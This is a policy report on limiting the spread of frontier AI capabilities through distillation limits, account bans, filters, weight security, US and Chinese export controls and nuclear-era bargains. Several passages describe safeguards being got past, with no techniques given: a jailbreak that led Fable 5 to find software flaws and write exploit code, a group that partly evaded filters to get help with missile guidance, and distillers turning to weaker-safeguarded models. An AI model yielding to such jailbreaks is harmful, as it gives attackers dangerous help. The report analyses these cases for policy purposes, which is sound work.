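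Restricting access to the strongest model doesn't fully stop its capabilities from spreading. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of browser attacks. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's top model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. One company's precautions may therefore protect its own model without doing much to slow the spread of cyber capabilities.

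Providers can make their answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, though *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learns something from summaries. The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could harm honest users. For example, a clinic that reaches the model through a reseller may be wrongly suspected and get worse answers without knowing it.

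### False identities and stolen credentials

Someone with a false account may only want answers and have no need to train anything. Banning them does not take back the answers they already have.

Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

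Account bans are also easy to get around. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. Some of the researchers worked on making viruses more dangerous.

Anthropic now requires identity checks from accounts that show signs of resale or use from unsupported countries, which makes both more expensive. But a check at sign-up does not help if a criminal steals a real customer's credentials. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group took AI access keys from business software companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

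Filters on requests and answers can work even when the provider doesn't know who the user is. They forced one researcher, who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals, to use Anthropic's weakest models, where Claude gave mainly clerical help. Filters are less useful when a request could serve either a harmful or a medical purpose. Anthropic's filters let through most of two projects on venoms and toxins because the company had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that providers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have verified as legitimate.

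### Contractors and partners

A handful of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was hosted, according to Fortune (2026). They used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

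The group could use Mythos, but nothing in these reports suggests that it obtained the weights. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It told The Next Web that it had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

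The damage appears to have been small. Anthropic had chosen the participating companies carefully, but the group got in through a supplier. A restricted programme that lends a model to a health ministry would be vulnerable in the same way through the ministry's software contractor. The provider can limit what each contractor's staff can reach and withdraw their access when their work ends. Logs may reveal an intruder, but only if somebody checks them against the list of authorised users.

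A partner who holds the weights can leak the model itself. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In early 2024 a version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

### Theft of weights and hosting abroad

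In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
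| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service in a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years, with up to $1 billion |

The RAND team judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Its first recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

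That advice conflicts with hosting a frontier model in many countries. A local data centre can give a government faster service and keep its citizens' data at home, but it adds another copy of the weights to protect. The host state can send police into the building or order local staff to cooperate. Foreign intelligence services may also find it easier to recruit a technician there than at the developer's headquarters. A site that would reach level 4 in the developer's country might therefore fall short of it abroad, even with the same locks and software.

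Limits on outgoing data offer some protection. Suppose the weights take up a trillion bytes and a small regional site sends its users 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40,000 bytes. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who used the whole connection would need about 290 days to copy the weights. But a trillion bytes also fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so the cap does nothing about a technician who can reach the machines. (The numbers are illustrative, and a busy site would have to allow much more traffic.)

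A supplier that doubts a site's security can run the frontier model elsewhere and put only a weaker model in the country. The government then gets local control of its everyday services but still depends on a foreign data centre for the strongest tools.

### Users who pass on results

A legitimate user can leak a dangerous result deliberately or by accident. A bank employee who uses a restricted model to find a software flaw could sell the details to criminals, or describe them in an email that criminals later steal. The criminals would get one flaw but not the ability to find more, so the harm ends when the software's makers fix it and users install the fix. A recipe for a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer. Vetting and contracts reduce the risk, and logs can help trace a leak, but none of these measures can take back the information.

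Large collections of harmless conversations are also valuable because developers can train models on them. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude that intermediaries, such as apps and routing services, had recorded from their users. This trade is hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A provider could forbid intermediaries to sell transcripts, but it would have to identify the sellers before it could cut them off.

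### Do users in developing countries leak more?

No published data show whether capabilities leak more often in some countries than in others. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per user or per request in each country, with the same monitoring everywhere. Anthropic publishes selected cases and totals for particular campaigns, but not these rates.

Counts of distillation by country income could easily mislead. The World Bank's 2025 list classed China as an upper-middle-income country, so a count based on it would place almost all the documented distillation in the developing world. But the firms responsible are among the world's strongest AI developers, and their conduct is very weak evidence of how a hospital in Malawi would use its access. Account locations are no more reliable, since most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one network that Moonshot, a Chinese firm, used appeared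 to be in Singapore and Japan.

Investigators also find more where they look harder. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic would have to run the same search on institutions elsewhere to learn whether that number is high.

Poorer governments' ability to protect their access is of some concern. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage stole login details from a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. An agency with the same weakness could lose its login details for a restricted model. But the same hackers also broke into European and Ukrainian organisations, and the reported intrusion into Mythos happened about two months before any Indian organisation is known to have received access. A supplier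 would learn more by inspecting how an agency protects its accounts than by looking at its country's income.

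## Government controls on models and chips

A foreign user of an American model depends on the US government as well as the company that hosts the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreign nationals, and users worldwide lost access the same day. The department used an export control, a type of law written mainly for goods and designs that cross a border.

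### How an export control works

A US company that wants to ship an advanced chip to a university in Jakarta first looks up the chip's classification number on the government's list of controlled items. It then checks whether items with that number need a licence for Indonesia. It also has to consider who will use the chip and for what, because some users and uses, such as military intelligence work, can require a licence even if the destination does not. If the company needs a licence, it applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

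The rules also apply if the university later sends the chip to another country or passes it to someone else in Indonesia. They can apply even when nothing leaves the United States. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the disclosure counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

BIS can act without the list by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that these letters do not necessarily go through the same review by other departments as licence applications.

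Model weights fit this system fairly well because they are a file that one party can send to another, but hosted access fits badly. A nurse in Nairobi who asks a hosted model a question gets only an answer and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to identify what the provider has exported. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. BIS also stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

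The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is useful for foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the rule covers, but less useful for users abroad. It also understates the risk of distillation, since Anthropic has reported campaigns of many millions of exchanges. Those campaigns are a reason to control bulk use by rival developers, but a nurse who asks a few dozen questions poses no such risk.

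Licensing individual users would also be difficult in practice, because a licensing office considers one applicant at a time and a popular model has hundreds of millions of users. A provider can usually estimate where a user is, but it rarely knows the user's citizenship.

### A control on weights that the US did not enforce

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also added a new category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The category exempted published weights, so a developer might have needed a licence to put a model in a guarded data centre in Nairobi, but not to publish the same weights for everyone.

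The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to countries and organisations that accepted security measures. Companies were to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, although some accounts say it did so in May 2025. The control on weights was therefore still law for those eighteen months, but it had no effect.

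The administration also wanted to sell more American AI abroad. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls. A developing country that accepts a package may get a working system sooner than it could build its own. It would also rely on American suppliers for every layer, so a later US restriction could affect the whole system at once.

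NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips through their operations outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that such shipments needed a licence. Nobody has established how many chips these companies bought in the meantime. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

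### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

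Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. The legal technology company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

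The administration was concerned that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

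Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when tested on the same tasks. It also reports that every model tested, even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

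If those tests are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI's researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

The government had some reason for caution. One successful jailbreak is weak evidence that worse ones exist, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks many kinds of dangerous help. Officials could reasonably have wanted a short pause for tests. But a ban by nationality was a poor way to get one, since it would have left American criminals able to use the same jailbreak and taken a useful tool away from foreign defenders.

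During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests, which Fable 5 then passes to an older model. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would help governments decide when to act. The draft scale has four criteria:

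- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can discover it.

The first criterion is a version of marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon technique would have scored low on it.

### Whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted

Accounts of the restoration differ because the legal restriction ended before most foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

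| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Export control lifted | Export control lifted, but only approved US organisations have access |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Still only approved US organisations |

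Bove wrote on 1 July that both models were available to their users again, which was true for Fable 5's users but not for Mythos 5's foreign partners. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore the partners' access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* confirms that after 30 June the model remained available only to approved US organisations. The European agency, ENISA, eventually began testing it, but without access to the newer version 5.1. Some partners could use the older Mythos Preview throughout the shutdown, as Techzine had reported in June.

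Mythos 5 therefore stayed restricted, though no longer by the export control. A foreign agency that wanted it in July had to wait for Anthropic and US officials to agree on who could have it. This could be worse for the agency than a formal licence system, where it could at least submit an application for a decision. Even the organisations approved on 26 June could lose access, since Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

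### Users in Africa and India

Yasmine Abdillahi points out in an article for the Atlantic Council that few African institutions relied on the two models, because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days. Some businesses had adopted it quickly, though. The South African start-up Siglia had 275 software bots building digital products for its clients, and its co-founder, Dewald van Staden, spent that Friday deploying new ones that ran on Fable 5. On Sunday morning he found that all of them had stopped, according to TechCentral. Anthropic's older models were still available, so switching to one automatically might have kept some of the bots running.

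Anthropic's model shutdown affected more people in India, the company's second-largest market according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Ashish Tandon, who heads the Indian security firm Indusface, told NDTV that teams had lost their models overnight, without warning or recourse. The shutdown led to proposals for a $5 billion fund for Indian AI and to calls for wider use of open models. The Indian government had already chosen 12 companies to build the country's own large models under its IndiaAI Mission, according to Outlook Business.

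These reports show that the order disrupted work, but nobody has published a count of the affected organisations in either place or an estimate of their losses. The longer-term effect for most users was probably on their plans. A bank about to build a service on an American model, for example, now had to consider what it would do if it suddenly lost access.

Abdillahi considers several responses for African governments. They could require AI companies to host models locally, but this would not fully protect them, because US export law generally applies to the technology and the company wherever the computers are. Buying from China would give them a second supplier, but they would still depend on foreign ones. Building African computing capacity and models might take five to ten years. She therefore thinks the most urgent step is for African countries to negotiate as a bloc. A bloc would have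 more influence than Malawi alone, but its members would first have to agree on a position, and that could take longer than the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks.

An individual organisation's cheapest protection against losing access to a model is a second one that it has already tested. A clinic could use a hosted model every day and keep a smaller open-weight model on its own server as a backup. This would not help a payments operator that needs the most capable model to find software flaws, because a weaker backup would miss some of them.

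### The November 2026 rule on chips

The next major change in US policy was a BIS rule on hardware, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply at once, while the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for weights. BIS can still control a particular model by sending another letter, since the June order did not rely on that category.

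The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them to China. All of these except Singapore are developing countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved organisations. In the other five countries, sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send chips to a Brazilian university, but not to send the same chips to an American cloud company operating in Brazil.

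A separate part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The calculation for one chip is

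TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for the named chips. Its middle row uses 21,000 TPP, which the law firm Pillsbury gives as the limit for chips that BIS will consider licensing for China case by case.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
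|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| A chip just under the limit for case-by-case China licences | 21,000 | About 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

For example, if a data centre in Kenya wants to buy 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company, it will exceed the threshold and its supplier will need a licence. If it rents the subsidiary only 700, it will stay below the threshold. Splitting the 800 between two sites makes no difference if the sites are linked and work as a single system. The threshold is low by the standards of frontier developers, which train their models on tens of thousands of such chips.

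The rule could also burden data centres that have no Chinese customers. Exporters have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. A large cloud company has staff for this work, but a small operator in Nairobi may not, so a cautious supplier might refuse to sell to it.

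The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on shipments. That reasoning is sound, because a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia much as it could on its own chips at home. But the rule's strictness towards Brazil or Thailand is harder to reconcile with the government's willingness to license some of the same chips for China itself.

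### China's Announcement No. 48

China has also begun to consider controls. In July 2026 a column in Business Standard cited reports that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had met large technology companies to discuss restrictions on their best models, including export bans. On 16 October China issued Announcement No. 48, which contains draft thresholds for controls on model weights and a registration requirement that is already in force.

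The announcement distinguishes between using a model as a service, as a hospital does when it sends questions to a model in Shanghai, and having custody of it by holding the weights, as a ministry does when it downloads them. The distinction avoids much of the legal difficulty that the US government created for itself in June. It also reflects the difference in risk between hosted access and a copy of the weights.

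The loss to countries that rely on Chinese open models would depend on where China sets the thresholds. If only the strongest models exceeded them, a Swahili health assistant would be unaffected, but a cybersecurity agency could lose the next model it had hoped to use.

### Security, protectionism and rival suppliers

Governments have good reasons to want some power over model releases. Developers profit from releases and may know less than intelligence services about who is planning attacks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent and fair process set out in law. The company's dispute with the US government was therefore more about evidence and procedure than about whether the government should have this power.

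The security a control provides depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The June order made foreign defenders wait longer for access. It could have delayed attackers only if it kept a rival from copying the model through distillation or theft, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that August anyway. The order probably did more harm than good for defenders in countries such as India or Kenya.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that tighter restrictions will not fully prevent the technology from spreading, and that restricting a model just before its release does nothing to slow its development. It adds that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation countries would need in a shared crisis. These are good objections to a blanket ban on foreigners, but they are less persuasive against a control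 on weights, since even an imperfect control might keep the most dangerous weights from some attackers for a few important months.

The charge of protectionism has some support. Every organisation on the June list was American, and the November rule favours American buyers in the countries it restricts. But there are other explanations. The US government can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, and the June order hurt a major American company as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The order may also have been related to the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

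The Business Standard column acknowledges that most past trade restrictions in the name of security were really mercantilist attempts to favour a country's own industry. But it argues that China's interest in similar curbs is a sign that the security concerns may be genuine, because China has used cheap models to extend its economic power and would lose some of that advantage. This is some evidence, but China could also want to keep its best technology from competitors, and the motive matters less to a developing country than whether it can get the model.

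TechCentral warns that American restrictions could drive developing countries towards China. This is plausible for everyday uses, because Chinese models are cheap and many are open. Such a shift would also be a security problem for the United States, because users who switch to a downloaded model are no longer subject to the American provider's monitoring and filters. But buyers who change supplier for reliability now also have to consider Announcement No. 48.

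Unpredictability makes this worse. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary testing process that President Trump set up on 2 June. The threat may persuade developers to cooperate, but foreign users such as hospitals still cannot know whether their models will work next month.

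Controls could be narrower and more predictable. The letter of 26 June approved named organisations along with their foreign employees, which shows that the government can license hosted access without checking every user's nationality. It could add a payments operator in Mumbai or a cybersecurity agency in Nairobi to such a list, publish the conditions for joining, and, except in an emergency, give notice before removing anyone.

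## Trading access for restraint

A supplier can withhold technology from a country through export controls, or offer it in exchange for restraint. In such an exchange, the recipient accepts limits on how it uses the technology and lets inspectors verify that it complies. Nuclear suppliers have made these bargains for decades, and several proposals for AI copy them.

### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the military ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does both by helping countries use nuclear technology and inspecting them for signs that they are diverting it to weapons.

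The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put the bargain into law. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. No member may supply such countries with nuclear material, or with equipment to process it, unless the IAEA can inspect the material. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for those who have it to share it. A member can lawfully acquire much of what it would need for a bomb, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes critics who call Article IV a "giant loophole".

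India's nuclear test of May 1974 exposed the weakness of older agreements that relied on promises without inspections. In the 1950s Canada had agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its spent fuel and used it in an underground test. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and so claimed to have kept its promise. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the inspections required by Article III did not apply to it.

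Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to allow inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. According to Miller, the United States also tried to stop sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and in each case it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening the inspections. But in 2008, after 34 years, the suppliers made an exception that gave India access even though it had still not joined the treaty.

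Some governments accept stricter limits than the treaty requires. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed not to make nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that the US State Department then seemed reluctant to treat these agreements as a standard for other countries. American law requires a framework agreement before any export of reactors or fuel and lists criteria for ending cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). A buyer can therefore learn in advance what might end its supply.

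The IAEA cannot punish a country that cheats. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the agency's board. This gives these suppliers a reason to support the agency, but also much of the say over how it treats the countries they supply.

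### Did civilian nuclear aid spread weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and combined statistical analysis with case studies of India and Pakistan. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear aid is proliferation-proof.

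Suppliers do not choose their customers at random, which complicates this result. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), a companion article, found that strategic interests explained nuclear cooperation much better than concern about proliferation did. Suppliers tended to help allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country surrounded by enemies may attract nuclear aid and want a bomb for the same reason, so some of the correlation could exist even if the aid had no effect. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

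Matthew Kroenig, one of the scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010), attributes the risk to a narrower kind of aid (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). Fuhrmann studied peaceful nuclear agreements in general, while Kroenig studied sensitive transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can share a good deal as long as they withhold a few items.

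Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The table shows his estimates of the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year from 1954 to 2000. Multiplying each percentage by his number of observations gives the approximate number of cases behind it.

| Definition of a power programme | Countries with a programme | Countries without one |
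|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (about 1 case) | 0.25% (about 14 cases) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (about 4 cases) | 0.20% (about 11 cases) |

The two definitions give opposite results, and the comparison rests on about 15 decisions. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth and industry or for politics. None of the estimated effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, and seven of the nine were negative. One positive estimate implied that a power programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, which would lift a yearly chance from 0.20% to 0.28%. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. Miller concedes that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so his results are evidence against a large effect but cannot exclude a modest one.

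Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, and India got its plutonium from one. Both could therefore be right, since power stations may have done little to spread weapons while other kinds of aid did more.

Miller attributes his result partly to the bargain itself. A power programme gives inspectors and spies something to watch, and it makes sanctions more damaging because the country needs foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Governments that wanted to hide a weapons programme often went without power stations. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, partly because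 American analysts expected it to do so through a power programme.

This suggests that an AI supplier keeps more influence if the recipient continues to depend on it. A provider can cut off hosted access, much as a supplier can cut off reactor fuel, but a recipient with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider. Inspections of declared users would also miss a government that obtains a dangerous model secretly, as inspections of declared nuclear sites missed much of Iraq's programme.

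### A supercomputer for the monsoon

In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, which many of its farmers depend on. American officials feared that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The United States refused to sell the model India had asked for but agreed to sell a less powerful one, the Cray X-MP/14. India had to accept limits on who could use the machine and for what, and American staff monitored it.

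India still built its own machines despite the bargain. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The PARAM divided each problem among many small processors working in parallel. These came from Inmos, a British chipmaker, so India avoided the American restrictions without making chips itself.

Being refused the larger Cray gave India a reason to build the PARAM, but its government valued self-reliance and might have built one anyway. The deal still seems reasonable for both sides. India's forecasters got a working supercomputer before the country could make one, and for a few years the United States kept some control over how Indians used its most advanced machines. The limits applied to a machine in a known building, where a monitor could see who came in and what they ran. A provider of hosted AI can log requests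 from anywhere, but a single request often reveals less about its purpose than an hours-long weather simulation does.

### The controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days by trying values one after another on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long on the same computers.

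In 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let software companies export encryption products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key with legal permission. Foreign customers had little reason to want a product that American officials might be able to unlock. They could also turn to software written abroad, because the mathematics of strong encryption was public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000.

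The offer failed mainly because the United States did not control the supply. It reasonably feared that criminals would use strong encryption, and they did. But people also came to depend on encryption for banking and shopping online, so a longer delay would have left many less safe. AI models that find software flaws pose a similar problem, because the defenders who need them may be as numerous as the attackers.

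### Proposals for AI

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of states modelled loosely on the nuclear treaty and the IAEA. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept its rules could join. The bargain would work as follows:

1. Members agree on safety standards for frontier models, aimed only at catastrophic risks, and each member enforces them in its own country.
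2. Experts from a central body, or from other members, check whether it does so.
3. The states that gain most from AI pay for benefits for the others. These could include subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash.
4. Members jointly keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to build them, from states outside the club.
5. A member that breaks the rules risks expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

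The benefits compensate states for the burden of the rules. O'Keefe says recipients should largely choose the benefits themselves, because many developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of what was promised. He also warns that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave the club and keep them. The club would therefore have to rely on benefits it can withdraw, such as hosted access, or on ones that would do little harm if misused.

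Expulsion deters a state only if it has no other supplier. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, though he acknowledged that China was trying to build its own. China has since become a serious alternative supplier of models, though not yet of the best chips. An expelled government could download GLM-5.3 the same day, if China still allowed it. O'Keefe also accepted that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop.

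The Trump administration has organised a coalition called Pax Silica. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* explains that the coalition grew out of worries about China's hold on the AI supply chain, including roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. Like O'Keefe's club, it is led by the US and concerned with supply, but its main purpose is to reduce dependence on China.

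*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced models and give its members access. The paper's examples include Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's fuel bank. Membership could be a reward for adopting stricter regulation or for limiting military AI. The collaborative could also use its models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, much as the Indian payments operator hoped to do with Mythos.

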